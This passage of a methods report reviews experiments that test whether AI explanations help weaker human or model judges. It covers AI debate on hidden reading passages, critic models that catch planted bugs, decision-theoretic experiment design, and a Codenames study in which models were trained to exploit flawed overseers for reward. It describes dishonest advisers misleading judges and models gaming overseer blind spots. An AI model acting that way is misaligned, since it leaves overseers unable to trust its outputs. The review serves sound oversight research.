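Most of these experiments take their questions from the *QuALITY* collection (2021). Pang, Parrish and colleagues hired 22 writers to create it, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. Each passage was up to 6,000 words long and was usually a science fiction story or a magazine article. Two writers each read the whole passage and wrote ten questions about it, with four possible answers per question.

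Two groups of online workers then tested the questions. In one group, five people tried each question, with only 45 seconds to skim or search the passage and choose an answer. People in the other group read the whole passage without a time limit and answered all 20 questions, which took most of them 50 to 60 minutes. Three or five of these readers answered each question. They also said whether the question had a single best answer, and earned a bonus each time they agreed with the majority.

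Pang and colleagues used the majority answer among the careful readers and the writer as the key. They kept a question only if it had a majority answer and most careful readers considered it answerable and unambiguous, which left 6,737 of 7,620 questions. The hard subset consists of the 3,360 questions that most hurried readers got wrong.

QuALITY's answer key comes from a vote among readers who had the full text and unlimited time. Each question cost $9.10, including the questions that Pang and colleagues threw away, which is much less than paying people to read whole books. Agreement on a typical passage, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.71, just above Krippendorff's threshold. When three new readers answered a sample of 367 questions, their majority vote matched the key on 97.0 percent of the easier questions and 89.1 percent of the hard ones.

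Hard questions are easier to misread, but the hard subset may also have a larger share of wrong answer keys because it was made up of questions that hurried readers failed. The same can happen with Humanity's Last Exam.

### Keeping only the unanimous questions

Two later studies of debate, in which advisers argue for opposing answers, chose their questions more strictly. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used only hard questions that every careful reader had answered correctly. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) did the same, and also required every careful reader to call the question answerable and unambiguous. Both studies reduced the four options to two, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one.

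Requiring unanimity removes most of the ambiguous cases. Suppose a question supports two readings equally well, and the writer and three careful readers each choose between them at random. At least three of the four will agree with probability 5/8, so the question will often have a majority answer. All four will agree with probability only 1/8. With five readers instead of three, all six people will agree with probability 1/32.

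The rule also discards sound questions. If each careful reader answers 10 percent of questions wrong, three readers will all answer a sound question correctly only 73 percent of the time, and five readers only 59 percent. Most of the remaining questions are easy for anyone who has read the story. An experimenter who applied the same rule to legal holds would keep the clear registers and discard the ones that confuse even careful managers.

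Some of the official answers are still doubtful. Michael and colleagues asked the debaters, who had studied the stories closely, how correct the official answer was. The debaters rated it completely arguable in 10 percent of cases and probably or certainly wrong in another 3 percent. Counting the arguable answers as half right, Michael and colleagues estimated that even a perfectly informed judge would match the official answer only about 92.5 percent of the time.

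### Short arguments and a glimpse of the passage

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for opposing answers, and each has a reason to expose the other's false claims. If lies are harder to defend than to refute, a judge who knows less than either debater should still tend to reach the truth.

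The early tests on QuALITY were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired people to write an argument of at most 500 characters for either the right answer or a wrong one, and to pick a few supporting snippets from the text. They gave 194 online workers 90 seconds per question. Some workers saw only the passage, some also saw the snippets for both answers, and some saw the passage, the snippets and the arguments. Workers were least accurate with the passage alone and most accurate with the passage and snippets, and adding the arguments did not help.

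A natural explanation was that neither writer had replied to the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added counterarguments, allowed five minutes per judgment and used 16 judges who had done well in a trial round. The judges answered 74.8 percent of questions correctly with only the passage and snippets, 72.8 percent when arguments were added, and 72.2 percent when counterarguments were added as well. The differences were not statistically significant.

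In both experiments, however, the judges could search the passage themselves, and the comparison group already had the snippets. The results therefore show that arguments added nothing for judges who had well-chosen quotations and a few minutes with the text. Neither experiment measured how much an argument helps someone who cannot see the text at all, which is closer to the position of a manager who has never opened the hold register.

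### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

Michael and colleagues hid the entire story from the judge. Nineteen people, twelve of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges, though nobody judged two questions about the same story. In a debate, two people who had the story argued for opposite answers. In the comparison condition, consultancy, the judge questioned a single adviser who had the story and argued for the wrong answer half the time.

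A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software marked as verbatim. A round of debate could therefore reveal at most 1.8 percent of an average story. A single adviser had twice these limits, so that judges in both conditions could receive equally long arguments and equally many quotations per round. After each round, the judge stated how probable each answer was and decided whether to stop. Her score was

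S = log₂(p) − 0.05·t,

where p is the final probability she gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times she chose to continue.

Because the score is logarithmic, the judge does best on average by stating her real belief. If she is 80 percent sure and says so, her expected score before the deduction for length is 0.8 × log₂(0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2), or −0.72. If she claims to be 99 percent sure, it falls to −1.34, because the penalty is severe when she is wrong. The deduction of 0.05 per round stops her from asking for more rounds until she has seen the whole story. A judge who gives the correct answer 80 percent has to reach about 83 percent for another round to make up for the deduction.

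The judges depended on their advisers. In 91 percent of debates, they initially gave each answer a probability between 45 and 55 percent, so they could infer almost nothing from the question and the two options alone. They chose the correct answer in 84 percent of the 154 debates and 74 percent of the 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and revealed only 3.5 percent of the story.

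Measured by average score, judges did worse with a single unreliable adviser than they would have done with none. A judge who said "50 percent" at the start and stopped would score exactly −1, while judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer succeeded 40 percent of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest adviser.

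The experiment was not perfectly controlled, because the researchers began collecting data in February 2023 but added consultancy only in June, and the participants changed over those months. Six of the nineteen participants belonged to the research team. When GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, judges were right in 78 percent of debates and 80 percent of consultancies, which is no real difference. GPT-4 was much worse than people at defending a wrong answer, so judges needed an opponent less to expose the error.

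### Measuring a floor and a ceiling

Khan and colleagues used stronger AI debaters and added two conditions for comparison. The judge sees only the question and the two answers in the floor condition, and also reads the whole story in the ceiling condition. Debates ran for three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. For each argument, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions, and a second copy of the model, which had no access to the story, picked the most persuasive. A program compared each quotation with the story and marked it as verified only if it matched.

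| Judges | No help | One adviser | Debate | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, Michael and colleagues | About 50% (starting beliefs) | 74% | 84% | 92.5% (estimate) |
| People, Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% (expected) |
| AI model, Khan and colleagues | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% (measured) |

The two figures of 92.5 percent agree only by coincidence. One is an estimate based on the debaters' doubts about the answer key, and the other is the score of a model that read the stories.

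With a floor and a ceiling, researchers can calculate how much of the information gap an explanation closes:

share of the gap closed = (accuracy with help − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For the model judge, debate closed (76 − 48)/(92.5 − 48), or about 63 percent, of the gap, and a single adviser closed about 13 percent. The ceiling condition also reveals any skill gap, because a judge who has the whole text lacks no facts. Even then, the model got 7.5 percent of the questions wrong. Every careful reader had answered those questions correctly, so most of these mistakes probably came from poor reading rather than errors in the answer key.

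The calculation is less certain for human judges. Khan and colleagues did not test people with the full text. They used the 89 percent accuracy of QuALITY's own readers, which they expected to be too low because they had kept only the unanimous questions. Those readers also chose among four options instead of two. If the ceiling is 89 percent, debate closes 97 percent of the gap, but if it is 95 percent, debate closes only 80 percent. The human floor of 60 percent came from a separate experiment on 24 questions, while the main experiment used 47 different ones, so part of the rise to 88 percent with debate could reflect easier questions.

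Still, debate had an advantage over a single adviser with both human and model judges, and with human judges the advantage was significant whether or not they could ask questions. Khan and colleagues also found that model judges reached the truth more often when debaters were more persuasive, but less often when a single adviser was more persuasive. An experimenter who tests only one agent's explanation should therefore not assume that a more convincing explanation is more informative.

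### The same methods without a hidden text

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues argued that hiding the passage limits the judge artificially, because the lasting differences between people and very capable AI systems will include mathematics, logic and creativity. They compared nine tasks, with 128 questions each. Three, including QuALITY, had an article that only the advisers could read. Five others covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, and in these the judge saw everything the advisers saw but was often a weaker model. The last task combined text and images. The answer keys all came from existing benchmarks, and the judges were all AI models.

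On the tasks with a hidden article, three of the four judges were more accurate after a debate than with no help, and the fourth was probably too weak to follow the arguments. But every judge did even better when it could read the article. On the text-only tasks without a hidden article, debate gave the two mid-strength judges little or no advantage over answering alone. The strongest judge, which was the same model as the debaters, did worse after a debate.

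Kenton and colleagues also examined cases in which a single adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. This is closer to a deference query than assigning the adviser a side by coin toss. On the tasks with a hidden article, the adviser's own choice was correct 88 percent of the time, and judges accepted it about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. In debates, judges rejected the wrong choices much more often, although they also rejected some right ones. If a manager approves whatever a usually reliable agent recommends, her accuracy will be high only because the agent's is, and she will miss the cases in which her own judgment was supposed to matter. An experimenter should therefore report the judge's accuracy separately for queries on which the adviser is wrong.

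### Studies from 2026 in which nothing is hidden

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied judges that are less capable than the models they judge. A strong model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is correct. The judge sees both the problem and the solution, so any remaining gap is one of skill. In one pair of models, the stronger model solved 62.5 percent of the puzzles and the judge solved 12.5 percent.

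The answer key needs no human readers. A solution to any of the 976 programming problems counts as correct if it passes a set of test cases, and a solution to any of the 120 puzzles counts as correct if it matches a target grid exactly. These keys are easy to apply and require no interpretation, but a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input, so the programming key can contain reference errors.

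Elasky and colleagues compared debate between a proposer and a critic with a condition in which only the proposer argues. They measured the judge's accuracy with macro-F1. For correct solutions, F1 combines the share that the judge recognizes with the share of its "correct" verdicts that are right. Macro-F1 averages this with the equivalent score for incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything. Adding a critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points for three of the five model pairs, although one of these gains fell to about 7 points with a simpler prompt. The other two pairs showed no benefit.

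Debate helped when the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs without a benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once a critic had spoken, treating the criticism as testimony to summarize. With only five pairs, this pattern is plausible but not established. If it holds for people too, an explanation will not help a manager with a skill gap unless it gives her something she can check.

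Carro, Mester and colleagues tested people without using a hidden text in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement in each pair. These statements are the answer key, so its quality depends on how well the researchers know each topic. In one pair, the true statement is that US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight, and the false one is that the policy concerned exploratory research.

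The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a mistaken belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Each participant chose a statement, read either a debate between AI advisers or a consultancy with a single adviser, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate (p = 0.028) and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent after a consultancy, a change that could easily be due to chance.

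The paper reports 507 human judgments, but these cover five experiments. The percentages for the debate condition are consistent with 92 people, of whom 38 answered correctly before the debate and 53 after it. Debate clearly led some people to correct their answers, but the group's final accuracy of 57.6 percent is not far above guessing. The debate group also started lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve, and the two groups finished less than 9 points apart. These results are much weaker than the 84 and 88 percent in the hidden-passage experiments. One likely reason is that the debaters had no shared text to quote from verifiably. Another is that many participants already believed something false, whereas people answering a question about an unfamiliar story start with no opinion. The manager who sees only the bare request resembles Carro and colleagues' participants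 in this respect, because she is almost sure that nobody needs the volume.

Without any induced beliefs, the five commercial AI judges chose the true statement about 85 to 93 percent of the time before reading any of the debate. This high floor leaves room for only a small improvement from an explanation. After the debate, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that was not statistically significant.

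The studies differ in what the judge lacks and in who or what settles the answer:

| Experiment | What the judge lacks | Source of the answer key | How the key can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues; Khan and colleagues | The story | Question writers and careful readers, unanimous | Everyone misreads the story in the same way |
| Kenton and colleagues | The article on three tasks, often ability on the others | Existing benchmarks | Errors in any of the benchmarks |
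| Elasky and colleagues | Ability | Test cases and exact target grids | A faulty program passes every test |
| Carro and colleagues | Knowledge of the topic | True and false statements by the researchers | The researchers are mistaken |

### What a score on a reading test can show

An experimenter could adapt the hidden-passage design to test the explanations that accompany a deference query. Some managers would see only the question of whether a live hold covers the volume, some would also see the agent's explanation, and some would read the register and the file tags themselves. If the managers with the explanation did almost as well as those with the register, the explanation would have conveyed what mattered. If even the managers with the register did badly, they would lack the skill to answer the question, and no summary of the register could be expected to fix that. The experimenter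 would know the right answer in every case and could repeat the test with hundreds of managers at little cost.

The judges in the published experiments mainly lacked information, since they could have answered nearly every question if they had read the story. Michael et al. and Khan et al. both acknowledge that their results may not extend to gaps in reasoning or other skills. Applying a legal hold requires some of those skills.

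A reading test also excludes the judge's values. Michael and colleagues told their judges to work out which answer the question writer had marked as correct, so a judge who preferred another defensible reading counted as wrong. They point out that in real use, judges would have to resolve an ambiguous question using their own situation, goals and reasons for asking. Whether to delete the volume likewise depends on the manager's priorities, which a reading test does not measure.

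The judges also have little to lose. Michael and colleagues paid their judges by the hour regardless of score, with only a leaderboard to motivate them. The second experiment by Parrish and colleagues shows that even modest incentives change how people answer. At first, the scoring made abstaining worthwhile only if a judge was less than 60 percent sure, and judges abstained on 7 to 8 percent of questions. When the researchers raised the threshold to 75 percent, judges abstained on 20 to 26 percent, and the share of wrong answers fell from 17–21 percent to 13–14 percent. A manager who could lose her job over a deleted file might ask for more information far more often than a judge answering questions about a science fiction story.

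Published stories create another difficulty when the judge is an AI model. QuALITY's science fiction comes from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and Michael and colleagues warn that language models have probably seen these texts in training. Advisers can remember a story without affecting the test, because they have the text anyway. But if the judge remembers the ending, there is no information gap, and the researchers would credit the explanation with knowledge that the judge already had. The model judge in Khan and colleagues' floor condition scored 48 percent, so it evidently remembered little of use. A newer model might remember more, so researchers should measure the floor again for every judge, although unpublished stories would be safer.

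Verified quotation may be the hardest feature to reproduce outside the laboratory. Model judges became less accurate when Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and kept the arguments, because advisers could lie more easily. Judges did better with quotations alone than with both. Khan and colleagues note that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge could not tell.

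In the storage case, an agent can quote a file tag, and a program can check that the tag exists. But other facts have no passage to quote. No document shows that there is no second copy of the records, so the agent can only report that it searched and found none. The hold register may also be confidential. Even in the reading experiments, Khan and colleagues judged that the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations in 26 percent of the debates that misled a human judge. Explanations will therefore probably work better in an experiment that lets the agent quote freely than they would in the storage case.

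### The case for testing missing facts first

Khan and colleagues chose the hidden-passage design after trying the alternatives. When the debaters and judge were copies of the same model with the same information, debate usually lowered accuracy, and the judge could ignore the arguments and rely on its own knowledge. When stronger models debated before a weaker judge, the judge did no better than when it answered alone. On mathematics and general-knowledge questions, the debater with the wrong answer often could not argue plausibly for it, and sometimes conceded. A long story contains enough material for a deceptive argument, and a judge who cannot read it has to rely on what the debaters say. The design also lets researchers use the most capable model as the judge, so that the judge's poor reasoning does not hide the effect of a good explanation.

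Failure on a simple test is also informative. If an explanation cannot convey one checkable fact to a judge who could use it, researchers have little reason to expect it to work when the judge must also learn the law and weigh a lawsuit against a lost backup. If researchers began with the harder case and the judges did badly, the researchers would not know whether the problem was the explanation, the judges' skill or priorities, or the answer key.

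Elasky and colleagues object that some of the benefit in hidden-passage experiments may come from finding evidence rather than from checking claims better. The objection is serious if the aim is to learn whether debate can help people supervise AI systems whose reasoning they cannot follow. It matters less for a manager who lacks only a fact, because the agent should explain itself by finding the right line in the register and showing it to her. A good result on a reading test is therefore direct evidence that an explanation can supply missing information.

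## Decision tasks in which the experimenters set the facts and the payoffs

A reading test can show whether a manager knows that a hold covers the volume, but a deference query requires her to make a decision. The right decision also depends on her priorities, which a reading test doesn't measure. An experimenter can set those priorities by assigning payoffs, so that every participant loses the same stated number of points for the same result. The experimenter can then calculate the best decision from the facts and the payoffs.

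### The storage case with stated odds and costs

Suppose participants play the operations manager. Each request concerns a storage volume drawn at random from a set of 100, and the experimenter gives participants these rules:

- Of the 100 volumes, 20 are under a live legal hold.
- All 20 carry a tag from the legal department. So do 30 of the other 80, because nobody removed the tag when the hold ended.
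- Approving the deletion of a volume under a live hold costs 10 points. Approving any other deletion costs nothing.
- Refusing costs 3 points, because it delays the backup.
- A register lists the live holds, but participants cannot see it.

A participant should approve if the chance of a live hold is below 30 percent, because 0.3 × 10 equals the 3 points she would lose by refusing.

| What she knows about the volume | Chance of a live hold | Expected loss if she approves | Loss if she refuses | Best answer |
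|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 2 | 3 | Approve |
| It has a tag | 40% | 4 | 3 | Refuse |
| It has no tag | 0% | 0 | 3 | Approve |
| The register lists a live hold | 100% | 10 | 3 | Refuse |
| The register lists no live hold | 0% | 0 | 3 | Approve |

If she knows nothing about individual volumes, she should approve every request, which loses 2 points on average. If the agent reports the tags, she should refuse the 50 tagged volumes, which reduces her average loss to 1.5 points. With the register, she would refuse only the 20 volumes under a live hold and lose 0.6 points on average.

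An explanation that reports the tag can therefore save her at most half a point per request. The tag alone cannot stop her from refusing to delete 30 volumes that nobody needs. So a test of the explanation should use 1.5 as its standard, rather than 0.6, which corresponds to the full-information decision.

### What participants need to know

An experimenter who knows the odds and payoffs may still leave participants to guess them. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that a study can call people's decisions flawed only if it gave them enough information to identify the best decision in principle. By "in principle" they mean that a perfectly rational person could have worked it out from what the participants received. This requires five components:

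1. the possible states of the world (the hold is live or it is not);
2. the possible actions (approve or refuse);
3. the signal, which is what the participant sees before deciding (the tag);
4. the data-generating model, which gives the probability of each combination of state and signal;
5. the scoring rule, which gives the points for each action in each state.

An experimenter can meet the requirement and still hide the register. A participant who knows only that 20 percent of volumes are under a live hold can work out that she should approve. If the register lists a live hold, her approval differs from the full-information decision, and the experimenter can report the resulting loss. But the difference is not evidence that she reasoned badly.

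One of Hullman and colleagues' invented examples illustrates the effect of a missing component. Participants decide whether to book flights after seeing an AI model predict whether each will be delayed, and they lose 50 cents for every wrong decision. They know that the model is right 80 percent of the time, but not how often flights are delayed. They also see a confidence score, but it does not provide the probability of a delay given the model's prediction.

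Suppose we ignore the confidence score, and the model is right about 80 percent of delayed flights and 80 percent of punctual ones. If 10 of every 100 flights are delayed, the model correctly predicts 8 delays and wrongly predicts another 18. A flight predicted to be delayed then has a 31 percent chance of being delayed, so participants should book. If half of all flights are delayed, that chance is 80 percent, and they should not. Nobody told participants what share of flights are delayed, so a researcher who accused them of relying too much on the AI would be blaming them for not knowing that number.

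Hullman and colleagues checked 46 published studies of people who made decisions with help from AI, all from conferences between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them, the task had a correct answer and some uncertainty about it. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but few met the requirements for doing so:

| Requirement | Met | Partly met | Not met | Too little detail to tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
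| Participants had enough information to identify the best decision | 7 | 3 | 25 | 4 |
| Payment and scoring used the same rule | 7 | 1 | 25 | 6 |

Two of the authors divided the papers between them and discussed only the difficult ones, so only one person judged many of the papers. The sample is also several years old. Even so, a few coding errors would not change the finding that most of the studies fell short.

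### Paying and scoring by the same rule

Participants paid by one rule can look careless when they are scored by another. In the storage task, suppose the experimenter pays participants by points but reports the share of their answers that match the register. Someone who ignores the tags and approves everything matches the register on 80 of the 100 volumes. Someone who refuses every tagged volume matches it on only 70, because she refuses 30 volumes whose hold has ended. The participant who ignored the explanation would rank higher on reported accuracy than the one who used it perfectly, although the second loses fewer points.

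Paying participants by the hour causes a similar problem, because they have to guess how much worse it is to destroy evidence than to delay a backup. Of the 39 studies, 14 paid a flat rate.

Hullman and colleagues allow an exception if participants state probabilities and the payment rule rewards them for reporting them honestly, as the logarithmic score did in Michael and colleagues' debates. The researcher can then work out what each participant should have decided under other payoffs.

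Asking participants to state probabilities also helps to locate their mistakes. A participant who understands the task can still lose points by starting from the wrong base rate, missing the signal, drawing the wrong conclusion from it, or choosing badly given her conclusion. Suppose she approves the deletion of a tagged volume. If she puts the chance of a live hold at 40 percent, she has understood the evidence but made a poor choice. If she puts it at 10 percent, the mistake came earlier, and the experimenter can ask whether she noticed the tag. If she did, she already had all the information the explanation could have given her about this volume, which points to a skill gap.

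### Faults planted in longer work

A storage request is simple enough to describe completely. A computer program or a long summary can go wrong in too many ways to list, but an experimenter can plant one fault and record it.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked paid labelers to write misleading summaries, each with a serious flaw that readers would take a long time to find. The writers also recorded the criticism that a careful reader should make. Other labelers then looked for flaws in the summaries, some with a list of up to eight criticisms written by an AI model. Those with the list found the intended flaw 45 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for those without it. Each figure has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

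Labelers with the list found more of the planted flaws, which showed that they were finding more real problems. They also made more criticisms overall, but they could have done that just by accepting bad suggestions. The writers of the misleading summaries judged about the same share of criticisms valid in both groups, 71 percent with the list and 73 percent without. However, each writer decided whether others had found the writer's own planted flaw, and nobody else checked those decisions.

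*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) used the same idea to train and test CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that criticizes computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They also tried to make sure that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Contractors who later compared criticisms agreed with one another more often when they had a description of the bug. They agreed most on whether a criticism had caught that bug, and less on questions such as whether the criticism was comprehensive.

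Results on inserted bugs only partly held for natural ones. Contractors preferred the AI-written criticisms to human ones more than 80 percent of the time on inserted bugs, but 63 percent of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to find. The natural bugs were not a representative sample either, because a person had already caught each of them.

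Training on planted faults can also narrow what a model looks for. Before McAleese and colleagues added a search step that lengthened its criticisms, CriticGPT had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Similarly, an agent trained on experiments in which the hidden problem is always a legal hold might stop mentioning other reasons to keep a volume, so its explanations would do worse in real work than in the experiments.

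In a smaller experiment, the researchers used a set of tests to determine the correct answer. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem passed the tests. Criticisms from an early AI critic did not help them significantly. The critic may have been too weak for such problems, since the researchers had to sample many solutions from ChatGPT to find one that worked.

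Knowing where a fault was planted also doesn't show whether the rest of the work is sound. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on mostly non-code ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors agreed in 24 percent of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters without its help gave similarly low ratings to only 6 percent of "flawless" answers. An experimenter who assumes that work is sound wherever nobody planted a fault will count some correct objections as false alarms.

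### Finding the fault and giving the right reason

An overseer may reject flawed work without having found the flaw. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains correct and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other subjects, including the invented language Lojban. Experts noted where the flawed solutions went wrong. AI models had to say whether each solution was flawed and, if so, name the error. Another AI model compared their answers with the experts' notes.

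Models that recognized flawed solutions about equally well could differ a good deal in how often they named the right error. The hardest test used arguments that reached the correct verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the problem in 40 percent of these arguments, and human experts did so in 26 percent.

The experts' low score may mean that the errors were hard to find, or that experts describe the same error in different ways. On the science questions, Recchia and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model both the correct and the flawed solution and asked it to describe the first error. It agreed with the solution's author 78.5 percent of the time. Some of the disagreements are probably o3's mistakes, but in others more than one step may count as the first error. Scoring reasons is more informative than scoring yes-or-no answers, but it brings back some of the ambiguity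 that planted errors were supposed to remove.

For the storage task, an experimenter can record in advance that the expected reason for refusing is the legal tag on the files. A manager who refuses for that reason has used the explanation, whereas one who refuses because she distrusts deletion requests would have refused without it.

### Overseers written as programs

If a program takes the overseer's place, the experimenter can control the program's mistakes as well as the facts. Researchers have done this with a simplified version of the party game Codenames. An AI model sees six good words and four bad words and gives a one-word clue. A fixed program then guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops when it reaches a bad one. The true score is the number of good words it guesses.

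The overseer is a short program that estimates this score by querying the guesser about which of two words is closer to the clue. If it makes all the necessary comparisons, it calculates the true score, so the reference contains no error. The researchers also wrote flawed versions. One ignores some of the bad words, another handles the good words inaccurately, and another misestimates how close the bad words are to the clue.

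They then trained AI models to exploit these flaws, using the reward

R = R_o + α(R_o − R_r).

Here R_o is the flawed overseer's score, R_r is the reference overseer's score, and α sets how much the model gains from the difference. With α at 0.375, a clue that the flawed overseer scores at 3 and the reference overseer at 2 gets a reward of 3.375, while a clue that both score at 3 gets 3. When the overseer neglected one of the four bad words, this incentive lowered the true score by about 0.65 words but the flawed overseer's score by only about 0.05, so someone who saw only the flawed overseer's scores would hardly have noticed that the clues had become worse.

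The researchers also tested two ways of helping the overseer. In one, the model lists the good words that its clue is meant to cover, so the overseer does not have to search for them. In the other, a second model points out a bad word that the guesser would choose too early, which helps an overseer who neglects bad words. Neither method corrects an overseer whose comparisons are biased. The researchers acknowledge that these results follow from the code, because they wrote both the flaw and a method that avoids the flawed step.

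The same limit would apply to a programmed operations manager. Before hiring anyone, an experimenter could program one to overlook every second tag, then check whether the experiment detects the mistake and whether a clearer explanation corrects it. But the experimenter would have to test real managers to learn whether people overlook tags in this way.

### Changes that the judge does not perceive

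Experimenters cannot find a flaw in a person or an AI model by inspecting code, so they have to infer it from the answers. A natural test is to change a decisive fact and see whether the answer changes. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) shows how this test can mislead.

Researchers studied AI judges that check written reasoning about an image. Suppose the text claims that a bar in a chart stands at 40 when it actually stands at 60. The researchers edit the image, but not the text, so that the bar stands at 40. A judge that uses the image should then change its verdict. The grounding score is the share of verdicts that change after such edits, minus the share that change when the researchers only save the image in a different form. A judge that never looks at the image scores 0, as does one that looks but doesn't notice the edit.

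Khanbayov and Kurban therefore added a second test on the original image, which measures how often the judge rates a correct text above one with a false claim about the image. If the two texts are equally plausible in themselves, a judge that ignores the image should do this at most half the time. The researchers tested nine judges on four datasets. In six of the 36 combinations, the grounding score was below 0.20 although the judge passed the second test more than half the time.

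The most extreme case was Llama-3.2-Vision on a set of 22 science questions, where it detected every false claim and had a grounding score of 0. Perception may not fully explain this result, because the researchers used a cutoff to convert the judges' numerical scores on that dataset into verdicts, and they report that this hid some changes in the scores. Four of the six cases come from the two larger datasets, which had about 100 questions each and are better evidence.

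The difference between the two tests gives an estimate of how often the judge can read the original image correctly but fails on the edited one:

missed edits = (detection rate − grounding score) − rate of change after re-saving.

With a detection rate of 0.80, a grounding score of 0.40 and a rate of change after re-saving of 0.05, the estimate is 0.35. This assumes that the image affects the verdict only through whether the judge's reading of it matches the claim. The estimate also does not distinguish a judge that never perceived the edit from one that perceived it but then relied on what it expected to see.

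In the storage case, an experimenter might change the register entry from "released" to "in force" and find that the manager approves both times. She may have ignored the register, or the status may be in a column she never reached. DelegationBench's matched pairs have the same ambiguity. To check whether the manager can read the register, the experimenter can show her the unaltered version with a true and a false statement about the hold and ask which is true. If she cannot tell, the register is too hard for her to read, and the experimenter can learn little from her approvals about how she weighs evidence.

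Khanbayov and Kurban also ran a program that had access to the correct answers, and it got perfect scores on both tests. They warn that this shows that the scoring code works but not that the edited images are valid, because the program's answers equal the labels by definition. In the storage task, a program that reads the register and applies the payoffs would also score perfectly, even if the experimenter had matched the register entries to the wrong volumes.

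People therefore have to look at the materials. Human checkers examined 50 edits from each of the two larger datasets and found all of them valid, but the error rate in each could still be as high as about 6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The researchers left out another collection of images because only 70 percent of its edits were valid after seven rounds of repairs, and they had required 95 percent in advance.

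### Whose values the payoffs represent

By assigning the payoffs, experimenters can determine exactly which decision is correct. But the assigned payoffs replace the overseer's own values, which the full-information decision is supposed to rest on. Participants also have little to lose, as in the reading tests.

The replacement is still useful for testing whether an explanation conveys knowledge. Stated payoffs let the experimenter judge whether more refusals were an improvement. Random assignment alone would not, although it would balance the managers' priorities between the groups with and without an explanation. Hullman and colleagues add that when payoffs are vague, participants guess what the researcher wants instead of applying their real values, and their different guesses look like differences in the quality of their decisions. This argument is convincing for a test of explanations,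 but it does not justify conclusions about what a particular manager should have decided at work.

Clear payoffs can also change what a task measures. In another example from Hullman and colleagues, participants see an election forecast, choose whether to vote, and earn money if their candidate wins a simulated election that ignores their vote. If voting costs something and participants know how the simulation works, the correct decision is never to vote. The task then has an exact answer, but researchers can't use it to learn how forecasts affect voters.

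Some participants will also keep to their own values despite the instructions. A records lawyer may refuse to destroy evidence whatever the payoffs. The experimenter can detect this with a few practice requests in which the chance of a live hold is given. Someone who refuses at 10 percent, where approving loses 1 point on average and refusing loses 3, is not deciding by the assigned payoffs, so her refusals in the main task are poor evidence that the explanation worked.

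To make the payoffs more realistic, Hullman and colleagues suggest studying how people in a given setting value the outcomes, then assigning those values to new participants. For the storage task, the experimenter could base the points on a survey of operations managers. The points would then reflect typical priorities in the profession, though not those of any one manager.

The task should also give participants information that the agent lacks, just as the real manager knows how much harm a missed backup would do. Suppose that refusing loses 3 points on some nights and 6 on others, and only the participant knows which. If the agent reports a tag, approving has an expected loss of 4 points on either kind of night, so the participant should refuse when refusing loses 3 points and approve when it loses 6. An explanation that frightened everyone into refusing would therefore help on the 3-point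 nights but do harm on the 6-point nights.

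## How errors in the reference change the measured result, and what accuracy costs

Even careful reference judgments are sometimes wrong. The myeloma panel's answers were wrong on at least 2.3 percent of questions after adjudication, and the debaters who studied QuALITY's stories doubted 13 percent of the official answers. Scoring managers against such a reference measures how often they agree with it rather than how often they decide correctly. The gap between these rates depends heavily on whether the managers and the reference make the same mistakes.

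### When the mistakes are independent

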